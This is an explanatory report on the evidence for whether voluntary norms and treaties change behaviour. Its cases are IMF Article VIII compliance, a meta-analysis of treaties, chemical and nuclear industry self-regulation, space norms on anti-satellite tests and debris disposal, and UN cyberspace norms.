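Researchers could test statistically whether a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) changed behaviour. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict the use of currency for current international payments, such as those for imports. The promise is legally binding and a country can't formally withdraw it, but the IMF neither directly rewards countries for accepting it nor punishes them for declining. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that the promise works through reputation, because markets expect a government that has made it to keep payments free, and the government loses credibility if it breaks it.

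The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% for non-signatories (1,326 of 1,746). After allowing for measurable differences between the countries, Simmons estimated that the commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points, a little over half of the 50-point raw gap.

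Von Stein used the same data to look at what countries did before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and the drop began about four years before signing. In those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF usually pressed a country to remove its restrictions before urging it to sign.

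Von Stein suspected that an unmeasured factor, such as a government's commitment to open markets, made countries both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. She therefore estimated three equations together, for the decision to sign, restrictions among signatories and restrictions among non-signatories. She allowed the unexplained part of the first equation to be correlated with those of the other two. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for this, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

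Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that already intend to comply and also hold them to that intention when complying becomes inconvenient. They added that a government might lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the change that came before signature.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. It included a variable marking the years after a country had signed, which predicts almost perfectly whether the country is a signatory, and a model of this type can't give reliable estimates with such a variable. Correcting for selection also explained little of the fall from 27 points to von Stein's 13. When Simmons and Hopkins reran the original analysis with von Stein's method of allowing for the passage of time, but without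 correcting for selection, the estimate was about 12 points.

For a new test, they divided the data into six-year periods and looked for pairs of countries that had restricted payments equally often in the first four years. One country in each pair signed in the fifth year and the other didn't sign at all. The two countries in each pair also had similar estimated probabilities of signing. The signing and non-signing groups were alike in most other respects, including membership of the GATT or WTO and openness to foreign capital, which served as signs of political will. They matched 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

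| Comparison | Reduction in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw gap between signatories and others | 50 points |
| Simmons's original estimate | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein's selection model | 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins's matched countries, year of signing | 18 points (95% interval: −1 to 36) |
| The same matched countries, one year later | 24 points (95% interval: 4 to 43) |

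The first row averages over all years, while the next two apply to a country in the second year after its last restriction, so the rows don't measure exactly the same thing. The matched estimates are imprecise, and Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching assumes unmeasured differences don't matter. For example, a finance minister who has just decided to free the currency might sign and lift restrictions in the same year, and the data would not distinguish this from an effect of signing. The exchange is still consistent with a real effect well below the raw gap. But it also shows that such numbers are fragile, since a routine choice about how to allow for time could halve one of them.

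### Treaties on six subjects

Studying one treaty can't show whether treaties in general work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, the researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. They combined the 82 that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties.

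Two members of the team, Poirier and Hoffman, summarised the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but they found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments earned diplomatic credit for signing it and faced few consequences for breaking it.

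Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only treaty design choice associated with better results, unlike procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. The researchers had planned to compare treaties by enforcement before they had results, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance pattern. But their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defined enforcement more broadly, to include "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties.

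This finding supports Downs and colleagues, but it also has the selection problem, because governments decide which treaties get enforcement mechanisms and may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. The result for trade also needs caution, because newer work on the WTO found the evidence less consistent. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, gathered 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, and these estimates varied widely in size and even in whether the effect was positive.

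The meta-analysis covered only treaties, which is its main limitation for judging norms of responsible behaviour. Its finding on enforcement compares one kind of binding agreement with another, so it can't show whether a non-binding norm does better or worse than an unenforced treaty. It also can't show how treaties between two countries perform, because the team included only treaties among more than two. The researchers converted results as different as trade flows and child labour to a common statistical scale, so the combined results don't show how many children or how much trade a treaty affected. On some subjects, there was too little rigorous research to tell whether a treaty had failed or had not been properly tested.

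Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation that follows. If so, a non-binding declaration might have some of the same effect. But governments may sign when they are about to change policy anyway, as many did with Article VIII.

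Some studies evaluate non-binding norms directly, but they often use weaker methods. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. The researchers asked informed people in four high-income countries what had changed, first after eleven months and again after four years. Both times, most knew of no significant change in policy or regulation resulting directly from the code. Interviews let researchers ask about causes, but the answers are still opinions about what would have happened without the norm.

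### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Researchers can sometimes test the effect of company promises more precisely, because an industry may contain hundreds of firms that made the promise and hundreds that didn't. In 1989 the US chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which set out more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own pollution targets. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive.

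The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this approach was enough to reduce pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of those firms belonged to the programme.

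Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than non-members of the same size and sector. Selection ran in the opposite direction from the IMF case, because the firms that joined had the most to gain from a better reputation. A simple comparison of pollution levels would therefore make the programme look worse than it was, so King and Lenox compared how fast firms improved.

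Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster than non-members. From 1990 onwards, non-members' annual reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were about 2 points larger. Someone who looked only at total emissions could therefore have mistaken the programme for a success.

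Whether membership itself slowed improvement is less certain. In one analysis, members improved more slowly relative to their sector, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the result was no longer statistically significant. However, this second test had little data because it depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

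A comparison with non-members can also miss benefits that spread beyond the programme. Members were supposed to help suppliers and customers manage chemicals safely, and the programme may have directed public pressure at firms that stayed out. King and Lenox suggest that it may have helped non-members more than members. Their measure also left out accidents and worker safety. But these possibilities don't support the claim that joining made a company clean up faster.

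Public anger may have produced both the programme and some of the industry's improvement. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. An industry under such pressure might well have improved without a code.

King and Lenox's results apply to the programme as it was in the 1990s. The industry replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

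The US nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and improve their plants. According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

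Nuclear operators had several advantages over chemical companies. There were fewer of them, and government regulation limited competition between them. They also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind them, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its plant's income.

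King and Lenox hypothesised from this comparison that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders, such as a regulator, an independent certifier or even the press. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly describes effective programmes as using pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often having third parties check compliance. Two industries are too few to show which difference mattered. Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to watch each other, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The institute's record is evidence only for a norm combined with a rule.

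### Questions to ask when someone says a norm worked

- **What were the parties already doing?** The trend before the promise matters as much as the level. If an improvement began earlier, look for evidence that the prospect of signing prompted it, such as internal records or statements from the time.

- **How did similar parties behave without the promise?** If everyone capable of the act has signed, there may be no comparison group. The next best evidence is a change in the norm's terms that came at a different time from other pressures.

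- **Did the promise cost anything to keep?** A signatory that gave up a sale, delayed a product or cancelled a weapons test when it had good reason to go ahead is more informative than years of compliance when nobody was tempted.

- **Who collected the evidence?** King and Lenox could test a voluntary programme only because a law forced members and non-members alike to report their emissions. A company's score on its own promises may show only that it publishes more documents, a problem that also affects the scores of AI companies.

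- **Was an enforced rule operating at the same time?** If so, the norm may have helped, but its share of the credit needs separate evidence.

- **How large was the effect, and how sure can anyone be?** "No significant effect" may mean that the norm did nothing, or that the study was too small to detect what it did.

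## What voluntary norms achieved in space

Outsiders can check much of what governments and companies do in orbit, because radars and telescopes track satellites and the larger pieces of debris. Two space norms have left enough of a record to judge: a pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and a guideline on removing satellites from orbit after use.

### Missile tests and their debris

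A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies up from the Earth's surface or an aircraft and hits a satellite. The fragments stay in orbit until the upper atmosphere slows them enough to fall. At an altitude of 250 kilometres this usually takes days or weeks, but at 850 kilometres it can take decades.

Four countries have destroyed satellites this way. The United States did so in 1985. In January 2007 China hit one of its own old weather satellites at an altitude of 863 kilometres, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). The impact created more than 3,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by Secure World Foundation, which monitors space weapons.

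The United States destroyed a failed intelligence satellite in February 2008 at an altitude of only 241 kilometres, and most of the debris burned up within two days. India's anti-satellite test in 2019 produced hundreds of fragments, but only one trackable piece remained in orbit by April 2022.

In November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite, in a test at an altitude of about 500 kilometres, above the International Space Station. The test created more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. The station's crew, which included Russian cosmonauts, had to take shelter, and the following June the station had to move to avoid debris from the test.

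Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all the anti-satellite tests of these four countries, including tests of other kinds of weapon. Of these, 2,773 are still in orbit, and roughly nine in ten of those came from China's 2007 test.

### The pledge of 2022

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles and that it wanted to make this an international norm. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*).

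The pledge is narrow. A country can keep it and still build these missiles, fire them at an imaginary target in space, or use them in a war. It can also test weapons already in orbit. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, point out that Russia's direct-ascent tests before November 2021 had hit nothing, so the pledge would have allowed them.

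The narrowness was partly deliberate. For years the United States had opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons without offering an alternative. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States and its allies then stopped arguing over which objects count as weapons and began to identify irresponsible behaviour. It is much easier to agree on whether someone has blown up a satellite than on whether a satellite is a weapon when its robotic arm could either remove debris or wreck another country's satellite.

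On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt resolution 77/41, which calls on all states to make the same commitment. The resolution isn't binding, and a state can vote for it without making the pledge. SpaceNews reported that only 13 countries had pledged six months later. A South Korean diplomat said the others needed time to review the domestic effects.

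By October 2023, 37 countries had pledged not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). By January 2025 the total had reached only 38, including the United States. That is about a fifth of UN members, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm usually needs before it spreads by itself.

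Which states have not made the pledge matters more than how many. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has pledged to stop. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ready for lift-off?* (2022) sets out their objections. China said the United States was giving up nothing because it had already proved its weapon. Russia complained that "certain states won't have a shield while others still have a sword". Both also said the pledge was too narrow, since it permits the development of the missiles and does not cover weapons in orbit. India said its own test had been responsible.

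The Ploughshares Monitor replies that the pledge restricts a kind of test and doesn't stop anyone from acquiring the technology. It also argues that countries with few satellites have the most to lose from debris. These points answer only part of the complaint, because a country that has never hit a satellite would learn more from a destructive test than the United States would, and so gives up more by making the same promise. But China and Russia can hardly make that argument for themselves, since both have already carried out such a test.

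### The record since the pledge

No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile from Earth since November 2021. The best evidence is the European Space Agency's (ESA) annual debris report. ESA (2026) classes about 2% of the break-ups in orbit over the past ten years as deliberate. That works out to two events, which India's and Russia's tests account for. The only evidence for 2026 is press coverage, but none of it mentions a new test, and other countries would quickly detect the debris from one.

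The United States also seems to be keeping its promise. It has not publicly withdrawn the pledge, and there are no reports of an American test that would break it. However, it has become less enthusiastic about space diplomacy. In June 2025 it told the UN's space committee that voluntary debris guidelines help make space more secure, but that December it voted against a General Assembly resolution on transparency and confidence-building in space, which passed by 173 to 3. It was also one of two countries to oppose the yearly resolution against an arms race in space, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records.

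The competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary said the country had weapons in orbit, the first such admission by an American official, according to Defense News' *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026).

In a weapons test in late October, a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from the ground, according to Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, which cites Reuters. Whether the projectile hit the missile is unknown. The test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft, according to two of the people quoted in *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Even if China had made the pledge, this test would not have broken it, because the weapon was already in orbit and its target was not a satellite.

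### How much restraint the pledge caused

Four years and eight months without a destructive test is weak evidence that the pledge worked. Between January 2007 and November 2021, countries destroyed satellites with missiles four times, or about once every four years. If such tests happened at random at that rate, we would expect 1.2 between the pledge and December 2026, and the chance of none would be about 29%. The true chance is probably higher, because a period that begins and ends with a test exaggerates how often tests happen. Eleven years also passed between the American test of 2008 and the next one, by India, before any country had made the pledge.

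The pledge can't have changed the behaviour of most countries that made it. When Austria joined, its representative said it had never developed the ability to carry out such a test, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*. The United States had the ability, but Panda and Silverstein think the pledge largely put into words what had been American practice since 2008. In July 2021, four months before Russia's test and nine before the pledge, the US defence secretary had told his department to limit long-lived debris. This is another example of the selection problem, since the countries that promised restraint were those that already intended to exercise it.

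The pledge may still have had effects that are hard to observe. Panda and Silverstein name France, Israel and Japan as countries with the basic technology to develop an anti-satellite missile quickly. A promise made before a country has such a missile may keep it from ever planning a test. A future American government that wanted to test would also have to break a public promise that did not exist in 2021. Because a test that nobody planned leaves no trace, evidence of this would have to come from officials or internal records.

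China, Russia and India have not destroyed a satellite since 2021 either, though none of them promised not to. The norm might have influenced them, but they also have their own reasons to avoid such tests. China, for instance, is putting many more satellites into low orbits, where debris from a new test could hit them.

There is better evidence that the pledge changed what governments say. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, credits it with encouraging other states to follow and building support for the UN resolution. Critics can now cite a standard against deliberately destroying a satellite, whereas in 2007 the US government could say only that China's test was inconsistent with the "spirit of cooperation" in space.

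Even complete success would have solved only part of the debris problem. In 2024, break-ups added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments, nearly as many as China's 2007 test. ESA attributes most of them to faults in propulsion systems. A different norm deals with spacecraft left in orbit, which can explode or collide long after their missions end.

### Removing satellites after use

In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, whose 13 members include the space agencies of the United States, Russia, China and India and the European Space Agency, published guidelines on debris. Under the guidelines, a satellite or rocket stage in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, should stay there for no more than 25 years after its mission ends. Operators can meet the limit by using the last of the fuel to lower the orbit, or by choosing an orbit low enough for atmospheric drag to bring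 the object down in time.

The guidelines are voluntary, although some countries have written similar limits into national law. ESA estimates compliance from tracking data without asking the owners, who might not answer. It treats a satellite that can steer as retired after a full calendar year without a manoeuvre, then calculates how long it will take to fall out of orbit. ESA revises these estimates from year to year.

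The table shows the share of satellites that met the 25-year limit, according to ESA's data, and the share that would have met a stricter five-year limit. It leaves out human spaceflight.

| Mass of satellite | 25-year limit, missions ended since 1990 | 25-year limit, missions ended since 2020 | 5-year limit, missions ended since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 62% | 88% | 67% |
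| 100 to 1,000 kg | 70% | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 62% | 57% | about 40% |

Compliance now looks excellent for all but the heaviest satellites, largely because most of the lighter ones were in orbits that met the limit without any action by their operators. Hardly any operators of satellites of up to 10 kilograms did anything at the end of the mission. Between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, the figures mainly reflect constellations, which are large fleets of satellites that work as one system. Almost 90% of constellation satellites comply naturally because their orbits are so low.

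An operator may have chosen a low orbit because of the guideline, but low orbits also allow faster connections, which is a sufficient reason for a company that sells internet access. The growth of constellations would therefore have raised the compliance rate even if no operator had read the guidelines. ESA's data can't be used to tell which reason mattered.

A fairer test is how often operators move satellites whose orbits are too high to meet the limit without intervention. Over the past decade, operators brought between 5% and 85% of these satellites within the limit each year, with a rising trend. ESA links some of this improvement to constellations too.

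Operators of heavy satellites have done worse. Of the satellites over 1,000 kilograms that have retired since 2020, 39% were in orbits that broke the limit, and their operators did not try to move them. Operators tried to bring another 4% within the limit but fell short, and they succeeded with 6%. A further 9% made a controlled re-entry, in which the operator steers the satellite down into the atmosphere. Heavy satellites would produce the most debris in a collision, and their operators' record has not improved. Space Intel Report noted in July 2024 that commercial operators had done better over the previous decade than governments, whose agencies wrote the guidelines.

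Rocket stages are a more encouraging case. Operators now steer more than 65% of them down in a controlled re-entry, up from about 10% ten years ago. This takes deliberate action, whereas objects in low orbits eventually come down on their own.

The best evidence for the norm may come from geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Air drag doesn't bring satellites down from that height, so operators can't comply by accident. They have to save fuel and push the old satellite into a "graveyard" orbit at least 235 kilometres higher. Operators attempted this with 85% to 100% of the satellites that retired there each year over the past decade, and succeeded with 70% to 90%. However, they have a selfish reason to comply, because a dead satellite drifting through this narrow band threatens working ones, including their own.

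Better compliance is still not enough to stop the growth of debris. A common target for successful disposal is 90%, but ESA thinks the rate will have to approach 100%. If present trends continue, ESA expects the risk in low Earth orbit in 200 years to be four times its first target for sustainability. Even perfect compliance with the 25-year limit would not reduce the amount of debris, because a satellite can be hit many times in 25 years.

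### The American five-year rule

Some regulators have replaced the guideline with a stricter limit. In September 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications in the United States, cut the limit for satellites in low Earth orbit from 25 years to five. Advanced Television's *ESA* contrasts this requirement with the older international guideline. The European Space Agency adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023.

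The FCC's rule applies to satellites launched after September 2024. ESA's figures for retired satellites stop at the end of 2024, so they can't yet show whether the rule has changed anything. The mid-sized satellites in the table already complied with the five-year limit at a high rate before the rule applied, mostly because constellations fly in low orbits.

The FCC issued its first fine over space debris in October 2023, but for breaching a different obligation. The television company DISH had promised in its licence to raise a retiring geostationary satellite, EchoStar-7, by 300 kilometres. The satellite ran short of fuel and ended up only about 122 kilometres above its old orbit. DISH admitted liability and paid $150,000.

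The fine is small for a large company, which may earn more than that by keeping a satellite in service a little longer. The licence is probably a stronger deterrent, because an operator that wants to serve American customers will need the FCC's approval for its next satellite. The space agencies agreed on a standard, and a national regulator then made a version of it compulsory for the companies it licenses, so the norm acquired penalties without a treaty. One fine is too little evidence to judge how well this works.

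### Should a treaty come first?

Attempts to agree on broader norms for space have mostly failed. Months after China's test in 2007, the European Union drafted a voluntary code of conduct for activities in space, which it released in 2008. Negotiations over the code broke down in 2015, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021).

In 2021 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 8 for a resolution that set up a working group on responsible behaviours in space. The group met in 2022 and 2023. Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* observed that delegates' views were converging on some points, including that states should avoid creating debris on purpose. But the group ended without a consensus.

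The committee then approved two rival successor groups. Britain's proposal for a group that would continue the work on behaviour passed by 166 to 9, and Russia's proposal for one on a binding treaty passed by 122 to 49. The General Assembly later merged them. The merged group spent its first session, in April 2025, on procedure and agreed on an agenda only in July (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*).

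Russia, China and Iran object that states should negotiate a binding treaty first. At the working group's session in July 2026, Iran's representative argued that norms of responsible behaviour are "inherently ambiguous, politically subjective" and risk diverting states from a treaty (Sayyadnejad, 2026, *Statement by Representative of the I.R. of Iran*). India, which has better relations with the West, abstained in 2021 for a similar reason. The objection has some support, because norms about behaviour have not kept weapons out of orbit.

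Supporters of norms reply that the practical alternative to a norm is no agreement at all. Treaty talks have been stuck for decades over which weapons to ban and how to verify the ban. Britain told the committee in 2023 that its proposal was meant to break this impasse and could lead to a treaty. States can also support both the restraint on tests and a legally binding ban, as Canada and France do.

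The timing also casts doubt on the claim that norms divert attention from a treaty. Russia and China presented their draft treaty in 2008, and it had made no progress for 14 years before the United States announced its pledge. The draft would not have done much about missile tests either. Asia Times notes that it limits the use of anti-satellite weapons but does little to restrict their development. The United States says the draft fails to define a weapon in space properly and has no robust way to verify compliance.

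Russia promotes its own voluntary norm, a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. It made the pledge in 2004, and 37 countries had done so by October 2025, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated). Almost the same number have pledged not to conduct missile tests. But the foundation also cites evidence that Russia may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Russia can deny having broken its pledge because there is no agreed definition of a space weapon, whereas no country could plausibly deny having blown up a satellite.

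### The six conditions applied to both norms

| Condition for compliance without enforcement | Pledge on missile tests | 25-year guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Little gain from a breach | Mostly met | Met in low orbits, less so in higher ones |
| Others can see a breach in time | Met | Partly: tracking is good, but the verdict is an estimate |
| A precise line | Met | Met |
| Few capable actors, all of them inside | Not met: one of four has joined | Partly: the main agencies agreed, but there are many operators |
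| Each expects the others to comply | Weak | Mixed |
| A breach has a cost without a court | Partly met | Weak, except where operators endanger their own satellites |

The pledge's greatest advantage is that states have little temptation to break it. Destroying a satellite with a missile has limited military value, because everyone can tell who did it and the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites. It also achieves less when the enemy has a network of hundreds of satellites. Armed forces can jam signals or hack systems instead, and Secure World Foundation finds that only non-destructive methods are in use in current wars. With these alternatives, states might refrain from destructive tests for years even without a norm.

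Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test is a reason not to rely on self-interest to prevent such tests. Russia went ahead even though the debris endangered its own cosmonauts and satellites. A government that decides it needs to prove a weapon or send a message may accept the damage to itself. Breaking the pledge would also damage a government's reputation, but Russia, China and India have avoided most of that damage by not making the pledge.

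The temptation to ignore the debris guideline is smaller but constant. An operator saves fuel by leaving a dead satellite in a high orbit, while everyone who uses that orbit shares the added risk of collision for decades. The operator may not suffer much embarrassment either, since ESA deliberately leaves satellite owners out of its report. A company with thousands of satellites at one altitude has more reason to follow the guideline, because it would suffer much of the damage from its own debris.

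## What voluntary norms achieved in cyberspace

UN members have endorsed eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. These are much harder for outsiders to check than the norms on satellites, because an intrusion into a computer network leaves no debris to track and the victim may not notice it for years. Two other norms have a more measurable record: an understanding between the United States and China on commercial hacking, and a custom among software companies and researchers for handling software flaws.

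### The eleven UN norms

In 2010 a UN group of governmental experts, a small committee from selected countries, reported that states had no shared understanding of norms for their use of digital technology. A later group agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. The next group met from July 2014 to June 2015 and wrote the eleven norms, as Kastelic recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026).

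That group's 20 experts adopted their report by consensus (Just Security, *International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security*), so the wording had to be acceptable to rival states. The United States got the norms it most wanted, on critical infrastructure, emergency response teams and requests for help. At the last minute, Russia added that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to hold its government responsible (Grigsby, *The 2015 GGE Report*, 2015). China had long resisted any mention of self-defence because it thought this would encourage attacks, and the term does not appear in the report.

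The table paraphrases the norms from the text that Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* reproduces.

| Norm | What it asks of states |
|---|---|
| A | Cooperate to make digital technology more stable and secure |
| B | Weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| C | Don't knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
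| D | Help each other act against criminals and terrorists online |
| E | Respect human rights and privacy |
| F | Don't intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| G | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| H | Answer appropriate requests for help from a state under attack |
| I | Keep supply chains trustworthy and limit the spread of malicious tools |
| J | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly |
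| K | Don't harm other states' emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks |

Norms C, F and K call for restraint, and the other eight call for governments to act. Norm F matters most for peace and security, but it has three gaps. It covers only acts that already break international law, it covers only intentional damage or impairment of a service, and it doesn't define "critical infrastructure". Grigsby found that the United States listed sixteen critical sectors, Japan thirteen, Canada ten and Germany nine. The American list was broad enough to include film studios, so North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures probably counted as an attack on critical infrastructure.

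In December 2015 the UN General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. A working group open to every member reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and a second one, which met from 2021 to 2025, heard more than 800 statements on the subject. Kastelic found no record of a state opposing the norms, although Cuba and Iran complained that too few countries had written them. Judged by formal endorsement, the norms are far past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but endorsing them required almost nothing of a government.

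A permanent UN body called the Global Mechanism took over in 2026. Its members failed to agree on an agenda in March, then adopted one in July at their first substantive session. Governments also used their right to exclude outside organisations, blocking 50 of the 92 that applied, and Russia alone objected to 43 (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026, *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). The excluded organisations include security companies and incident responders, who are often the first to see an attack.

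### Passing laws and holding back from attacks

Few governments have publicly explained how they carry out the norms. Australia, Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom have published such explanations, and Russia has published one based on a different list of norms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a checklist for carrying out the norms in February 2025. At the UN, states could agree only to take note of a similar checklist.

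*A UN Effect?* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026), the most detailed study, covers the European Union and identifies 55 EU measures that serve the norms, including laws, policies and institutions. One is the NIS2 Directive, which requires operators in sectors such as energy, health and banking to manage security risks and report incidents. Pawlak and Rupp judged implementation strongest where legislation assigns a defined duty and gives an authority the power to enforce it. In those areas, the EU is carrying out voluntary international norms through enforced rules.

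The study measures compliance much better than effect. Pawlak and Rupp counted any measure that matched a norm's aims, whatever the reason for adopting it, and found that EU institutions rarely mentioned the UN norms when they acted. The EU's work on cybercrime began in the early 1990s, two decades before norm D. Pawlak and Rupp suggest that the norms may have had little influence, or that officials may have absorbed them so thoroughly that they no longer cite them. A list of matching measures can't show which explanation is right, but records of how officials drafted the laws could help.

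The study also found that the EU had done more on norms about taking action than on norms about restraint, partly because EU members keep control of their own national security. It therefore provides little evidence on whether European states hold back from attacks. For norm F, it lists the EU's definitions of critical sectors, its declaration on international law, its military strategy for cyberspace and regular meetings of national cyber commanders. These may help governments defend themselves or know the legal limits, but none of them shows that a government decided against an attack it could have carried out.

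### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

States have a poor record of restraint. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly welcomed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States has since charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and another on the Ukrainian grid a year later. Iranian officials have blamed the United States and Israel for an attack that disrupted fuel stations across Iran in 2021. Hakmeh and Kaspar describe cyber operations against power and communications as a standard feature of armed conflict.

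Some intruders have gained access to infrastructure without damaging it. In February 2024, agencies from the United States and four allies reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied involvement. Even if the agencies were right, China could argue that it had complied with norm F, because the hackers had not yet damaged anything.

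Norm C has had little visible effect either. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article from March 2026, points to compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos from which criminals have defrauded people of an estimated $75 billion since 2020. Their locations are known, and some local authorities protect them. The article treats this as a plain failure to apply the norm. A lawyer for one of these governments might reply that "internationally wrongful acts" are acts by states, which would exclude ordinary fraud. The EU reads the underlying legal duty more broadly. It holds that a state must also take feasible steps against private attackers once it knows or should know about them, but need not monitor every network on its territory.

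Russia briefly acted in line with norm C. In June 2021 President Joe Biden pressed President Vladimir Putin to stop criminals in Russia from attacking American infrastructure, and said the United States would respond if they continued. In January 2022 the Russian security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and cooperation largely ended. Relations between the two governments influenced the arrests at least as much as the UN text that both had endorsed six years earlier.

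The norms may still have had some effect. Governments may have cancelled attacks without outsiders learning of them, and researchers have no comparison group because every state has endorsed the norms. But the attacks show that endorsement alone is a poor guide to what a government will do in a war or when preparing for one.

### Slow attribution and permitted spying

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, takes time because intruders pass through other people's computers in several countries and may imitate another group's methods. At the Global Mechanism's July session, states also complained that government operations, criminal gangs and activist hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that some governments use such gangs and hackers so they can deny involvement (UNIDIR, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*).

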